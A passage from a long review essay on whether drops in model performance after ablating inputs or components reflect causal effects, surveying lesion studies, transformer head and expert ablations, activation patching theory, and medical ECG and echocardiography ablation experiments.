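*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) tests models that predict a person's next choice from their past choices and rewards. The researchers swap reward histories between participants and compare the change in each model's predictions with the change in an oracle's, which serves as the known answer. They separately measure how much access to the rewards improves prediction. A model can predict well from past choices alone, so good predictions don't guarantee that it responds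 to rewards correctly. Other studies could use the same design.

Experiments on internal components can show how a performance drop comes to differ from a causal effect, because researchers can remove any combination of components and trace what happens next. But these experiments leave the input intact, so they can't show how often the two differ for X-rays or heart signals. The correlations between components also come from training, whereas those between a chest drain and a collapsed lung come from hospitals and patients.

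### A network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, studied a network of 19 neurons that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. They silenced each neuron and cut each connection, one at a time, and recorded the new scores. They then removed many combinations of neurons or connections to estimate Shapley values.

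Silencing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections hardly changed the score, but cutting only the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than any other single lesion.

The explanation is that neuron 0 represents the choice to do nothing. An input neuron, numbered −4, excites it, and its connection to itself holds it back. If only the self-connection is missing, neuron 0 becomes overactive and the player freezes. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 as well solves the problem:

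| Self-connection | Connection from neuron −4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Plays |
| Cut | Intact | Freezes |
| Intact | Cut | Plays |
| Cut | Cut | Plays |

If playing counts as 1 and freezing as 0, ablating only the self-connection lowers performance by 1, and ablating only the connection from neuron −4 lowers it by 0. Their Shapley values are ½ and −½. The real network showed the same pattern, with a high positive value for the self-connection and a large negative value for the other one, which had looked unimportant in single lesions. Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect, after experiments in which a second lesion restored an ability that the first had damaged.

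The rankings of whole neurons disagreed too. Neuron 0 ranked first by Shapley value, although silencing it alone had almost no effect. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. I think the two numbers measure different things, since only the drop from silencing neuron 0 alone measures the effect of losing it from an otherwise intact network. The freezing mechanism explains the results for the connections better than the result for the neuron, because silencing neuron 0 removes the overactivity together with the connection that restrains it.

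They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activity. These changes agreed with the performance drops from single lesions but were unrelated to the Shapley values. Both measurements came from the same lesions, so neither could show what happens when two parts are missing. A researcher who had only the single lesions could have mistaken the agreement for confirmation of their ranking.

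The two approaches agreed better in a much larger model. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley values for the 256 subnetworks, or "experts", that each process part of the text in the language model Mixtral 8x7B. One expert in an early layer had by far the highest value in that layer. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the layer's other seven experts made little difference. On a set of school mathematics problems, removing one high-ranking expert did about as much damage as removing the 70 lowest-ranking ones. Single ablation works well for a component like this, which matters a great deal and has no substitute.

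### Simulated strokes with a known answer

Stroke researchers can't choose which parts of a patient's brain are damaged, so they have to infer what each area does from the injuries that happen to occur. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (2024) tested four ways of doing this. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues took the real injuries of 581 patients, divided the brain into 41 areas, and invented brain functions that depended on areas they chose. Of these functions, 41 depended on one area and 50 depended on two.

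Two of the methods assess one area at a time. The first correlates damage in the area with the patients' scores, and the second compares the scores of patients with and without damage there. The third trains a program to predict the scores from the damage in all 41 areas, then retrains it with each area left out in turn, so it measures a retraining drop. The fourth uses a similar program to estimate scores for combinations of injuries that no patient had, and calculates Shapley values from them.

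The table shows the percentage of areas that each method correctly classified as responsible or not:

| Invented function | Correlation | Damaged vs undamaged | Retraining drop | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all or nothing | 33 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| One area, graded | 29 | 46 | 96 | 95 |
| Two areas, both needed, all or nothing | 22 | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| Two areas, either suffices, all or nothing | 39 | 47 | 98 | 93 |
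| Product of two areas, graded | 19 | 33 | 53 | 59 |
| Average of two areas, graded | 19 | 33 | 52 | 64 |

The single-area methods nearly always found the responsible areas, but they also wrongly identified many others. A blocked artery tends to damage neighbouring areas together, so an area that isn't responsible can appear to be because its neighbour is. Correcting for the total size of the injury raised the accuracy of the damaged-versus-undamaged comparison from 48% to 71% for one all-or-nothing area, which was still well below the accuracy of the other two methods.

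The retraining drop worked even though either of two areas was enough for the function, because the areas were redundant in function but not in information. The function fails only when both areas are damaged, so the program needs data on both to predict the failure. Redundancy usually hides a region from the retraining drop, and it would do so here if strokes always damaged the two areas together. The program could then predict the failure from either area alone, and both retraining drops would be zero.

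The low accuracies for two graded areas exaggerate how much credit was misplaced, because any credit to a wrong area counts as an error, however small. In the last two rows, the retraining method gave only 8% or 9% of its total credit to wrong areas, compared with 89% for correlation.

There are better reasons for caution about real patients. For the retraining and Shapley methods, Zavaglia and colleagues trained the program in more than one way and kept whichever was more accurate, which is possible only when the answer is known. Noise also caused errors. When they added 10% noise to the all-or-nothing models in which either area sufficed, the retraining method gave 95% of its credit to the wrong areas, yet its reported accuracy was 100%, and these two figures are hard to reconcile. The Shapley method gave 23% of its credit to the wrong areas, with a reported accuracy of 98%.

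### Attention heads in a model of single cells

The sharpest disagreement comes from Kendiukhov (2026), *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, which studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in 30 million cells. Some biologists hope its attention weights reveal which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well they matched a database of known regulatory relationships, ablated the highest-ranked ones, and measured the AUC for predicting which genes respond when another gene is suppressed.

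| Heads ablated | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

None of the changes in performance from ablating top-ranked heads was statistically significant, but the drop from ablating random heads was. Kendiukhov also found that ablating top-ranked heads changed the model's logits 23 times as much as ablating the same number of random heads. The top-ranked "regulatory" heads therefore looked far more important than random ones when measured by their effect on the logits, but less important when measured by performance drop.

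Kendiukhov concludes that the information is spread redundantly through the network, but the result may also be explained by where the score was measured. The baseline of 0.704 equals the AUC Kendiukhov reports for scores taken from the attention weights in layer 13. If the ablation tests used those scores, ablating anything in a later layer couldn't affect them. This would explain why removing all 18 heads in layer 14 left the AUC exactly at its baseline.

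If the AUC was measured at layer 13, that might explain why random heads seemed more important. The signs of regulation were strongest in late layers, so many top-ranked heads may come too late to influence layer 13, while random heads are spread over all 18 layers. The logits and the AUC would also describe different outputs, which is enough to make the effect on the logits disagree with the drop in AUC. Random heads from the same layers as the top-ranked ones would be a better matched control.

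The score was a weak test of regulation because the variance of each gene's activity predicted the responses with an AUC of 0.881, even though variance doesn't show which gene regulates which.

### When patching and ablation disagree

Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. It measures the effect of switching between two values that both occur in practice, whereas zero ablation measures the effect of changing the component's current value to zero. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out when the two interventions give different results.

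The theory assumes that each component adds a contribution to a total score, whose sign decides the answer. Let c be a component's contribution on the input under study and c′ its contribution on the other input. Then

**change in score from patching = c′ − c**

**change in score from ablation = −c**

The two are equal if c′ is zero. Otherwise, either can be larger. Khemais gives an example that works with just two components, each contributing −½ on the input under study and 1 on the other input. The score is −1, so the answer is B:

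| Change to one component | New contribution | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −½ | −1 | B |
| Ablation | 0 | −½ | B |
| Patching | 1 | ½ | A |

Patching either component flips the answer, but ablating either one doesn't. Ablation can also have an effect when patching has none. If a component adds 3 to the score on both inputs, ablating it lowers the score by 3, but patching it changes nothing.

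Khemais calls the first case redundancy, because the other component still supports answer B. It is also a mismatch of reference values, like the one that made attribution and ablation disagree in Dhawan's model of the fly brain. Khemais points out that the pattern looks like the self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, even though nothing in this example repairs itself.

Small trained transformers showed the same gap. They looked up a value by its key, and a marker indicated whether the key was written plainly or in code. In one network, patching one component in the first layer flipped the answer 85% of the time. When that component was removed by editing the network's weights, 57% of the answers to coded keys were still correct. Nearly all the wrong answers came from reading a coded key as a plain one, so the ablation had damaged the decoding but not the lookup.

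In another network, two ablations caused opposite errors, a difference that overall accuracy could hide. Removing one attention head made the network treat 93% of the plain keys as coded, while it still answered 96.3% of the coded ones correctly. Removing that head together with another component from its layer made the network read 97.7% of the coded keys literally, while it answered 99.7% of the plain ones correctly. If the two kinds of question were equally common, accuracy would be close to 50% after either ablation.

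The simple theory adds up contributions as if they were independent, but removing a head also changes the input to later components. Across 39 ablations, the theory's predictions became less accurate as this interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

### Where an accuracy drop did track the effect

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) measured ablation effects, patching effects and accuracy for the same attention heads. They gave the language model Pythia-410M sixteen short reports that disagreed about an item's state, such as whether it was open or closed, and asked which state had more support. They studied how much the model's preference between "yes" and "no" changed when the number of reports supporting one state rose from 4 to 12.

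The study compared three sets of eight heads. One set was chosen using similar language questions and another using only strings of repeated symbols. The third was random, with the same number of heads from each layer. The patching score is 100% if patching reproduces the whole effect, and it falls if patching overshoots.

| Set of heads | Effect removed by ablation | Patching score | Accuracy drop |
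|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen on language | 73.4% | 76.6% | 15.2 points |
| Chosen on symbols | 42.8% | 46.3% | 8.2 points |
| Random | 5.9% | 7.2% | 0.8 points |

The sets ranked in the same order on all three measures, and the accuracy drop was roughly proportional to the effect that ablation removed. This is the best evidence here that a performance drop can track a causal effect. The conditions favoured agreement, because the effect concerned the evidence needed for the right answer, so weakening it was bound to cause mistakes. The method also chose heads that scored well on both ablation and patching, without considering accuracy, so the agreement between ablation and patching was partly guaranteed by the selection.

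Such comparisons also depend on the ablation removing the intended component. Huang compared two ways of ablating single heads in a language model. A transformer mixes the heads' outputs in a step called projection, so a naive ablation after this step doesn't cleanly remove one head. The effects it measured had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from a corrected ablation before the projection, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap. The corrected method ranked the heads almost the same way on new data, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

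### Removing a feature and amplifying it

Removing a feature shows only what it contributes at its current strength, so removing an inactive feature changes nothing, even though amplifying it may change the output a lot. The chest drain results had a similar asymmetry, since painting a drain in changed the most biased classifier's confidence much more than painting one out.

*GAN Dissection* (2018) studied an image generator whose internal units controlled objects such as trees. Setting certain units to zero removed trees from a picture, and turning them on at a chosen place made trees appear there. The paper combines both interventions in one number, the average causal effect, which is the amount of the object with the units on minus the amount with them off. This captures the effect of units that are inactive in a particular picture, which ablation alone would miss, but it doesn't show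 how much of the difference comes from each intervention.

Amplification can also miss a real effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tested both interventions on a toy network whose true features were known. In one case, the learned feature pointed opposite to the true one. Amplifying it pushed the output below zero, but the network's last step turned negative values into zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0. Pushing the feature the other way would have been a simple check.

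Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for features that affect whether a language model speaks as an assistant or as an assigned character. They added or subtracted twice each feature's peak activity and had another language model describe how the text changed. Amplifying some of the features made the model break character and comment on the role as an assistant would. But subtracting twice the peak is a much stronger intervention than removing the feature, and it alters the model's activity even where the feature was absent. A change in the text therefore shows what the feature can do, but the model may not use it that way in ordinary conversation.

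The slope of a model's output with respect to a feature can indicate what removing that feature will do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tested four language models and found that slopes correctly predicted the sign of the ablation effect far more often than probes did. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect information in a network's activity, so it can find information that the network never uses.

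### The studies side by side

| Study | Removal measure | Comparison | Agreement | Likely reason for any gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Change in AUC after flipping drains | Change in predictions | Poor: predictions moved by 0.13, AUC stayed the same | Gains and losses cancelled in a balanced test set |
| *A deep learning based approach identifies regions more relevant than resting‐state networks* | Performance drop from ablating brain regions | Variation in saliency | Good for the selected groups, none for single regions | Other regions may compensate for a single loss |
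| *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* | Number of symbols deleted before the answer must change | Attribution scores | From no better than random to nearly perfect | Slopes depend on how the network computes its answer |
| Fakhar and Hilgetag | Drop in game score from single lesions | Shapley values from multiple lesions | Poor for the most important neuron | One connection restrains the effect of another |
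| Dixit and colleagues | Accuracy drop from removing experts | Shapley values | Good for the top expert | Little gap, since this expert had no substitute |
| Zavaglia and colleagues | Retraining drop | Known responsible areas | 95–100% of areas correct for all-or-nothing functions, 52–53% for the product or average of two areas | Small amounts of credit to wrong areas |
| Kendiukhov | AUC drop from ablating heads | Change in logits | Opposite rankings of regulatory and random heads | Redundancy, or a score taken from an earlier layer |
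| Khemais | Errors after removing a component | Answers flipped by patching | Partial: 43% errors, 85% flipped | Different reference values, and support from other components |
| Li and colleagues | Accuracy drop from ablating heads | Effect removed by ablation, and patching score | Same order for all three sets | Little gap, since the effect was central to the task |
| Huang | Naive ablation of single heads | Corrected ablation | Almost none: correlation of 0.057 | The naive method didn't isolate single heads |
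| *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* | Ablation of a known feature | Amplification of the same feature | Failed in one case, where amplification measured 0 | Wrong direction, and an output that can't go below zero |

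## Does a large drop show that the region causes the outcome in the world?

Even when a performance drop and a model effect agree, both describe a trained model, whereas a doctor or scientist often wants to know what causes the disease. Training rewards a model for predicting the outcome, and anything that tends to accompany the outcome helps with that. At least four kinds of input can therefore produce a large drop without having any world effect:

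- A symptom. Fever helps a model to detect flu, but flu causes the fever, and bringing the temperature down doesn't cure the flu.
- A proxy. If a dataset records how sour sailors' food was but not how much vitamin C it contained, a model can predict scurvy from sourness, because citrus fruit has plenty of both. Adding vinegar would prevent nothing. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* also uses scurvy as an example, and notes that measuring vitamin C would probably have given a more accurate picture of what prevents it.
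- An input that shares a cause with the outcome. Ice cream sales predict drownings, since hot weather increases both.
- An artefact of data collection. Hospital staff take portable X-ray machines to patients who are too ill to move, so a "portable" marker on the image can predict disease.

### A watermark on photographs of dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, created an artefact of this kind on purpose. They added the same translucent watermark to 80% of their dog photographs and 20% of their cat photographs, then trained networks to tell the animals apart. They trained a second group of networks with the watermark on half the photographs of each animal, and a third group on photographs without it.

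The first group of networks reached an AUC of 0.92 on new photographs with the same link between watermarks and dogs. Their AUC fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals, and to 0.86 when no photograph had it. The networks had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, although it has no effect on whether an animal is a dog.

Subtracting each group's AUC on clean photographs from its AUC on watermarked sets gives the performance drop from removing the watermarks:

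| Watermarks in training | Drop when watermarks go with dogs | Drop when watermarks are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.06 | −0.07 |
| Equally common | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| None | −0.05 | −0.03 |

In the first row, removing the watermarks lowers the networks' performance on one test set and raises it on the other, although the networks are the same in both columns. Even the sign of the drop therefore depends on how the test photographs were put together. The last row shows distribution shift, since these networks were trained on photographs without watermarks and performed worse when one appeared.

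The same thing happened with brightness. Clark and colleagues darkened half of a set of animal photographs and brightened half of a set of vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these photographs reached an AUC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when brightness was no longer correlated with the class.

Attribution maps were little help in finding the shortcut. Five common methods gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of an average pixel in all three groups of networks. Whether the watermark had been informative explained at most 3% of the variation in these scores between the first two groups. Some of the importance was justified, because even the networks trained without watermarks reacted to them. Testing the networks on photographs in which the watermark was uninformative distinguished the groups much more clearly.

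### A true cause with no drop

A region can also affect the outcome in the world even if ablating it causes no drop. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, and a model predicts strokes from both the drug and the patient's current blood pressure. The drug adds no information beyond the blood pressure, so a well-trained model doesn't use it. Ablating the drug column doesn't change the model's performance, even though giving patients the drug prevents strokes.

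Joint ablation can expose a backup, but it doesn't reveal the drug's causal role here. Removing the drug and blood pressure together lowers performance no more than removing blood pressure alone, because the model never used the drug. A new model trained without blood pressure would use it. The drop from ablating a true cause therefore depends on whether the input also contains its consequences.

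### When a model effect marks a direct cause

*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which a model effect identifies a cause in the world. It studies features that take the value 0 or 1, and measures the average change in the model's predicted probability when a feature is changed from 0 to 1.

Their first theorem states that a feature's average model effect is non-zero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. A direct cause is one whose influence doesn't pass entirely through other recorded variables. In the stroke example, blood pressure is a direct cause. The drug is an indirect cause, but it would count as direct if nobody had recorded blood pressure.

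The theorem has four conditions:

1. **The inputs include no consequences of the outcome.** This rules out fever in a model that detects flu. It also rules out most diagnostic images, because what an X-ray shows of a disease is usually a consequence of the disease. For images, Cheng and colleagues instead consider what causes the label. That makes sense if someone assigned the label by looking at the image, but not if it came from a blood test.
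2. **The data are faithful to the causal graph.** Variables are independent only where the graph implies it, and never because effects happen to cancel out. The earlier example with the label x₁ × x₂ breaks this condition, since both features cause the label but each is independent of it when considered alone.
3. **The model matches the true conditional probabilities.** For every combination of inputs, its output must equal the real probability of the outcome. This has to include the combinations that setting a feature creates, where models often extrapolate badly.
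4. **There are no unobserved variables.** The dataset must contain everything relevant to the system.

Once all the direct causes are known, no other input adds information about the outcome unless it is a consequence of the outcome. So if none of the inputs are consequences, those that aren't direct causes have zero effect on the output of a model that matches the true probabilities.

The other half of the theorem, that every direct cause has a non-zero effect, needs a stronger condition. The proof shows that a direct cause changes the predicted probability in at least some cases, but it does not rule out that these changes average to zero. Suppose half of the patients with a disease have type A and half have type B. Without a drug, 50% of each type recover. With it, 90% of type A and 10% of type B recover, so the average effect is zero. If doctors give the drug to 80% of type A patients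 and 20% of type B patients, 74% of treated patients recover, compared with 50% of untreated ones. The drug and recovery are therefore associated, and the example meets all four conditions. Averaging the squared changes instead would avoid the problem.

Cheng and colleagues tested the theorem on data from random causal graphs and reported that the features with non-zero effects matched the direct causes almost perfectly. But their results were below 100%, which is impossible under the formula they printed for the match. They may have measured the share of direct causes found, which would ignore false positives.

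A more informative test used simulated car insurance claims. The outcome was the cost of a claim for the driver's own car, and its direct causes were the damage, the car's value and theft. A logistic regression and a random forest both reached 98.6% accuracy. In the regression, the six largest average effects all belonged to categories of damage or theft, but the car's value wasn't in the top ten. In the forest, a severe accident had an effect of 0.173 and a cost of about a thousand for the other car had an effect of 0.139, both larger than the 0.132 for theft. Neither is a direct cause, since an accident raises the cost of the claim by causing damage and also raises the other car's cost. High accuracy is evidently not enough to meet the third condition.

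### False positives when causes are hidden

The fourth condition rarely holds outside simulations, so Cheng and colleagues extend the theorem to two kinds of hidden direct cause. In the first, the data include something that influences the hidden cause, called an activator, such as a prescription when nobody recorded whether the patient took the drug. In the second, the data include a consequence of the hidden cause, called a proxy, such as stained fingers when nobody recorded smoking. Activators and proxies also have non-zero model effects, and Cheng and colleagues accept them as substitutes for the hidden causes.

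Some other features then have non-zero effects too. Suppose a hidden severity S determines the outcome, and a laboratory reading G equals S plus the machine's calibration error E. If the data include G and E, the best model subtracts E from G to recover S, just as the earlier least-squares model subtracted shared noise. E then has a non-zero model effect, although the machine's error is unrelated to the patient's health.

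An independence test can catch this. E alone is unrelated to the outcome, so testing each feature for association with the outcome would remove E and keep G. The test also removes a feature that only shares a hidden cause with the proxy, such as the room temperature if warmth also disturbed the machine.

The test fails when the misleading feature is associated with the outcome. Suppose a hospital's protocol influences the dose of a drug, the dose influences recovery, and the hidden severity of the illness influences both the dose and recovery. A high dose under a cautious protocol suggests that the patient is very ill, so the model uses the protocol as a clue to severity. The protocol passes the test because it is associated with recovery through the dose, even though it isn't a direct cause. Cheng and colleagues found between 2 and 10 such patterns in every 100 random graphs. They may be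 more common in real hospitals, since doctors choose treatments according to severity.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that no causal interpretation is possible if a hidden direct cause has no recorded cause or consequence. With two such causes in their simulations, the models were right about 80% of the time and the method found 80% to 86% of the direct causes. With six, the models were right about 65% of the time and the method found 69% to 74% of the direct causes. Their conclusion may be too pessimistic, because a hidden cause that is unrelated to every input acts like random noise, which the first theorem allows. The method may have missed more causes with six hidden causes because noisier data make effects harder to estimate.

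### From model effects to performance drops

One direction of the first theorem does apply to ablation. If all four conditions hold and a feature isn't a direct cause of the outcome, the model doesn't use it, so ablating it can't change the performance. Under those four conditions, a non-zero drop would therefore indicate a direct cause.

But ablating a direct cause may not lower accuracy, even if its average effect is large, because accuracy changes only when a score crosses the cut-off. The theorems also assume that a feature changes from one real value to another. If an ablation instead replaces the feature with a black patch, the model's response to the patch could lower accuracy even if the feature causes nothing.

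Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, offer a way to keep these questions apart. Instead of defining importance, they define what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant, and they give several definitions. A feature is functionally irrelevant if the model's output never depends on it. It is irrelevant to risk if the best model without it has the same expected loss as the best model with it, which corresponds to a retraining drop of zero. It is statistically irrelevant if it is independent of the outcome, and causally irrelevant if setting it in the world doesn't change the outcome. Applied to the examples above, with squared loss and the best possible model, the definitions disagree:

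| Feature | Does the output depend on it? | Is there a retraining drop? | Is it associated with the outcome? | Does it have a world effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, for detecting flu | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drug, with blood pressure also in the input | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration error | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A cause recorded in two identical columns | Depends on the model | No | Yes | Yes |

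A method that works well for one column can be wrong for another, so Raskutti and colleagues advise comparing methods only if they test for the same kind of irrelevance.

### Brain volumes and family history

Otapo, Khodabandelou and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, trained a network on the records of 2,649 people. It had to diagnose dementia and predict who would get worse within three years. They then marked whole groups of inputs as "never measured" for a sample of participants and recorded the drop in AUC:

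| Inputs removed | Drop for diagnosis | Drop for progression |
|---|---|---|
| Brain volumes from structural MRI | 0.099 | 0.016 |
| PET scans and spinal fluid measurements | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Cognitive tests | Not in the input | 0.062 |

Removing brain volumes caused the largest drop in performance for diagnosis, but this doesn't show that losing volume causes Alzheimer's disease. The disease shrinks the brain, so the volumes are at least partly a symptom. Their high rank also depends on Otapo and colleagues' decision to withhold cognitive tests from the part of the network that predicts diagnosis. Doctors use those tests to make the diagnosis, so including them would have made the predictions circular. For progression, where the network could use the tests, removing them lowered performance about four times as much as removing the brain volumes.

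Removing family history raised the AUC for progression. Otapo and colleagues suggest that correlated inputs, chance or the network's response to the altered input explains the increase, and they reject the causal interpretation that having relatives with dementia protects people. The dataset also included APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, so family history may have added little information.

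### A method with causal guarantees

Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, propose a measure intended to explain the data rather than a particular model, and their subtitle promises "causal guarantees". To measure the importance of a feature, the method:

1. Removes from every other feature whatever depends on the chosen one, for example by subtracting the part that a linear regression predicts from it.
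2. Trains a model on the altered features.
3. Trains another model on the altered features plus the chosen one.
4. Takes the difference in performance.

This prevents redundancy from hiding a feature's importance. When Janssen and colleagues simulated the outcome x₁ + x₂ and added a near-copy of x₁, the retraining drop for x₁ shrank to almost zero. With linear regression, the new method gave x₁ and x₂ about equal importance, because step 1 removes from the copy what it shares with x₁.

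The method also correctly assigns zero importance to the calibration error E. Removing E's influence from the reading G leaves S, which already predicts the outcome perfectly, so adding E doesn't improve the prediction.

Janssen and colleagues prove that a feature has positive importance if and only if it is "blood related" to the outcome, meaning that the feature causes the outcome, the outcome causes the feature, or the two share a cause. Fever and ice cream sales would both qualify, so positive importance doesn't show that a feature causes the outcome. In their simulation, the two features with high scores were a consequence of the outcome and a feature that shared a hidden cause with it, and neither affected the outcome. The method correctly gave scores near zero to the two unrelated features, even though performance dropped substantially when the model was retrained without one of them.

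The proof assumes that the data follow a multivariate normal distribution and are faithful to the causal graph. Under those assumptions, a feature is blood related to the outcome exactly when the two are correlated, so an ordinary squared correlation would give the same guarantee. In practice, the method can also detect interactions that a correlation may miss.

In a test on breast cancer data, Janssen and colleagues combined ten genes known to be associated with the disease with 40 genes whose values they had shuffled. The linear regression version of their method found all ten and gave 39 of the shuffled genes a median importance of zero. This is a good result for detecting association, but shuffled genes have no relation to cancer, so the test couldn't show whether the method separates causes from consequences. Step 1 can also fail. In river data with strongly related features, neither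 of the two techniques they tried removed all the dependence.

Janssen and colleagues defend their broad definition by pointing out that observational data can't always show whether one variable causes another. If X causes Z and Z causes Y, the three variables show the same pattern of independence as when Z causes both X and Y, but changing X changes Y only in the first case. Telling the two cases apart requires further evidence, such as knowing that X came before Z or running an experiment that changes X.

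## How should an ablation study be run and reported to support a causal claim?

A performance drop supports the claim that a model relies on a region only if other explanations for the drop are unlikely. Two medical studies from 2026 show how to test the most common alternatives. One measured how much a heart-rhythm detector's performance fell, and the other measured how much the outputs of two heart-ultrasound models changed.

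### Occluding parts of the heartbeat

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity. Each normal beat has a small P wave as the upper chambers contract, a tall QRS complex as the lower chambers contract, and a T wave as they recover. In atrial fibrillation the upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, so the P wave disappears and the gaps between QRS complexes become irregular. Doctors diagnose the condition from these two signs.

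Mishra, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation from ten-second ECGs with 12 leads, which record the heart from different angles. They tested it on 20,000 recordings from other sources, 1,308 with atrial fibrillation. They located every beat by its tallest peak and overwrote one interval per beat on all 12 leads. The intervals lay at fixed distances from the peak, so they could overwrite where a P wave would have been even in patients who had none. As a matched control, they overwrote the same total duration at random positions.

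| Interval overwritten | AUC | Drop in AUC | Sensitivity | Drop in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | – | 87.1% | – |
| P wave | 0.707 | 0.268 | 19.6% | 67.4 points |
| QRS complex | 0.726 | 0.250 | 6.3% | 80.8 points |
| T wave | 0.956 | 0.019 | 60.6% | 26.5 points |
| Random, same duration | 0.962 | 0.014 | 76.1% | 11.0 points |

Overwriting the P-wave interval reduced the network's AUC for detecting atrial fibrillation about 20 times as much as the control did, so losing that much signal can't by itself explain the drop.

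The choice of metric matters even with a good control, as the T wave results show. Ablating the T wave lowered AUC barely more than the control did, but it lowered sensitivity more than twice as much. The scores of patients with atrial fibrillation probably fell below the cut-off without their ranking relative to other patients changing much. Reporting only sensitivity would have made the T wave appear to play a substantial role.

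Flattening the P-wave interval mainly caused the network to miss most of the real cases of atrial fibrillation. This is a little surprising, because removing the P wave from a healthy recording should make it look more like atrial fibrillation. The network may use the ripples that replace the P wave in atrial fibrillation as evidence of the disease, and flattening removes them. Or a flat stretch at the same point in every beat may look like part of a regular rhythm. Copying in the same interval from another patient with atrial fibrillation would help distinguish these explanations.

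The random control doesn't rule out the second possibility, because its gaps fall at irregular points in the beat. A closer control would overwrite an equally long stretch at a fixed point in every beat, such as the quiet period after the T wave. This control would also be imperfect, because the ripples in atrial fibrillation continue through that period.

Mishra and colleagues also ran a test that didn't require them to choose the intervals. They ranked the time points with integrated gradients, using zero as both the method's baseline and the fill value. Removing the top 10% of points lowered AUC by 0.072, compared with 0.010 for a random 10%. The top-ranked points may form longer runs than random ones, so some of this gap may come from the shape of what they removed, as with scattered pixels and solid blocks in photographs.

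### Replacing the left ventricle

In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim studied two networks that estimate ejection fraction from a 32-frame ultrasound video: VideoMAE, a transformer, and R(2+1)D, a convolutional network. Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Experts had traced the outline of the ventricle, and Han and Kim asked whether the estimates depended on what was inside it.

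Han and Kim call their fill, pixels drawn at random from the rest of the scan, composition-matched because it keeps the usual mix of brightness and destroys the structure. They applied it to the ventricle, then to an equal area elsewhere as a control, and calculated for each video

**dependence = size of the change after replacing the ventricle − size of the change after replacing the control region**

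If replacing the ventricle lowers the estimated ejection fraction from 60% to 48%, and replacing the control region lowers it from 60% to 58%, the dependence is 12 − 2 = 10 percentage points. This is a model effect, not a performance drop, because the formula doesn't use the true ejection fraction.

Replacing the ventricle moved the estimates of R(2+1)D, the more accurate network, six times as much as replacing the control region did. For VideoMAE, the effect was twice as large as the control's. On ultrasound videos of children, replacing the ventricle moved R(2+1)D's estimates 3.4 times as much as replacing the control region.

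The control probably doesn't match the ventricle exactly. Blood looks dark on ultrasound, and the fill left out both the ventricle's own pixels and the darkest pixels in the scan. Replacing the ventricle would therefore brighten it, while replacing a patch of tissue with other tissue pixels changes its brightness less. Han and Kim interpret the difference between the two ablations as dependence on the ventricle's structure, but some of it could come from the change in brightness. Pasting in another patient's ventricle would keep the region dark.

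A network that doesn't depend on the traced ventricle might still depend on something outside the tracing. To check this, Han and Kim used a symmetric ablation. They replaced the area that each network's attribution map marked as most important, excluding any part inside the tracing, using the same method and kind of control as for the ventricle. The estimate depended on the marked area but not on the ventricle in only 3.3% of videos for VideoMAE and 4.8% for R(2+1)D. It depended on neither in 62% of videos for VideoMAE and 13% for R(2+1)D, so the experiment doesn't show where the estimate came from in those videos.

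### Two frames or all of them

Ablating a region in only some frames of a video can hide its effect. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in all 32 frames of each video, VideoMAE's estimate moved twice as much as it did for the control region. Experts had traced the ventricle in only two frames, when it was fullest and when it was emptiest. Those frames define the ejection fraction, which makes them a natural choice for ablation. Replacing the ventricle only there moved the estimate by 0.0173 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0182 for the control region, a ratio of 0.95 that made the ventricle look unused.

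The other 30 frames still showed the ventricle, so the network could compensate for the two where it was replaced. Both results are correct, but they support different claims. The two-frame result supports the claim that replacing the ventricle in two frames mattered no more than replacing tissue. A report should give the number of frames so that readers don't apply this result to the whole video.

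### Repeating the measurement

Because the fill and the position of the control region were random, the dependence of a given video varied from run to run. Han and Kim therefore measured it in two independent batches of three runs. If A and B are a video's average results in the two batches, then

**reliability = covariance of A and B ÷ variance of (A + B)/2**

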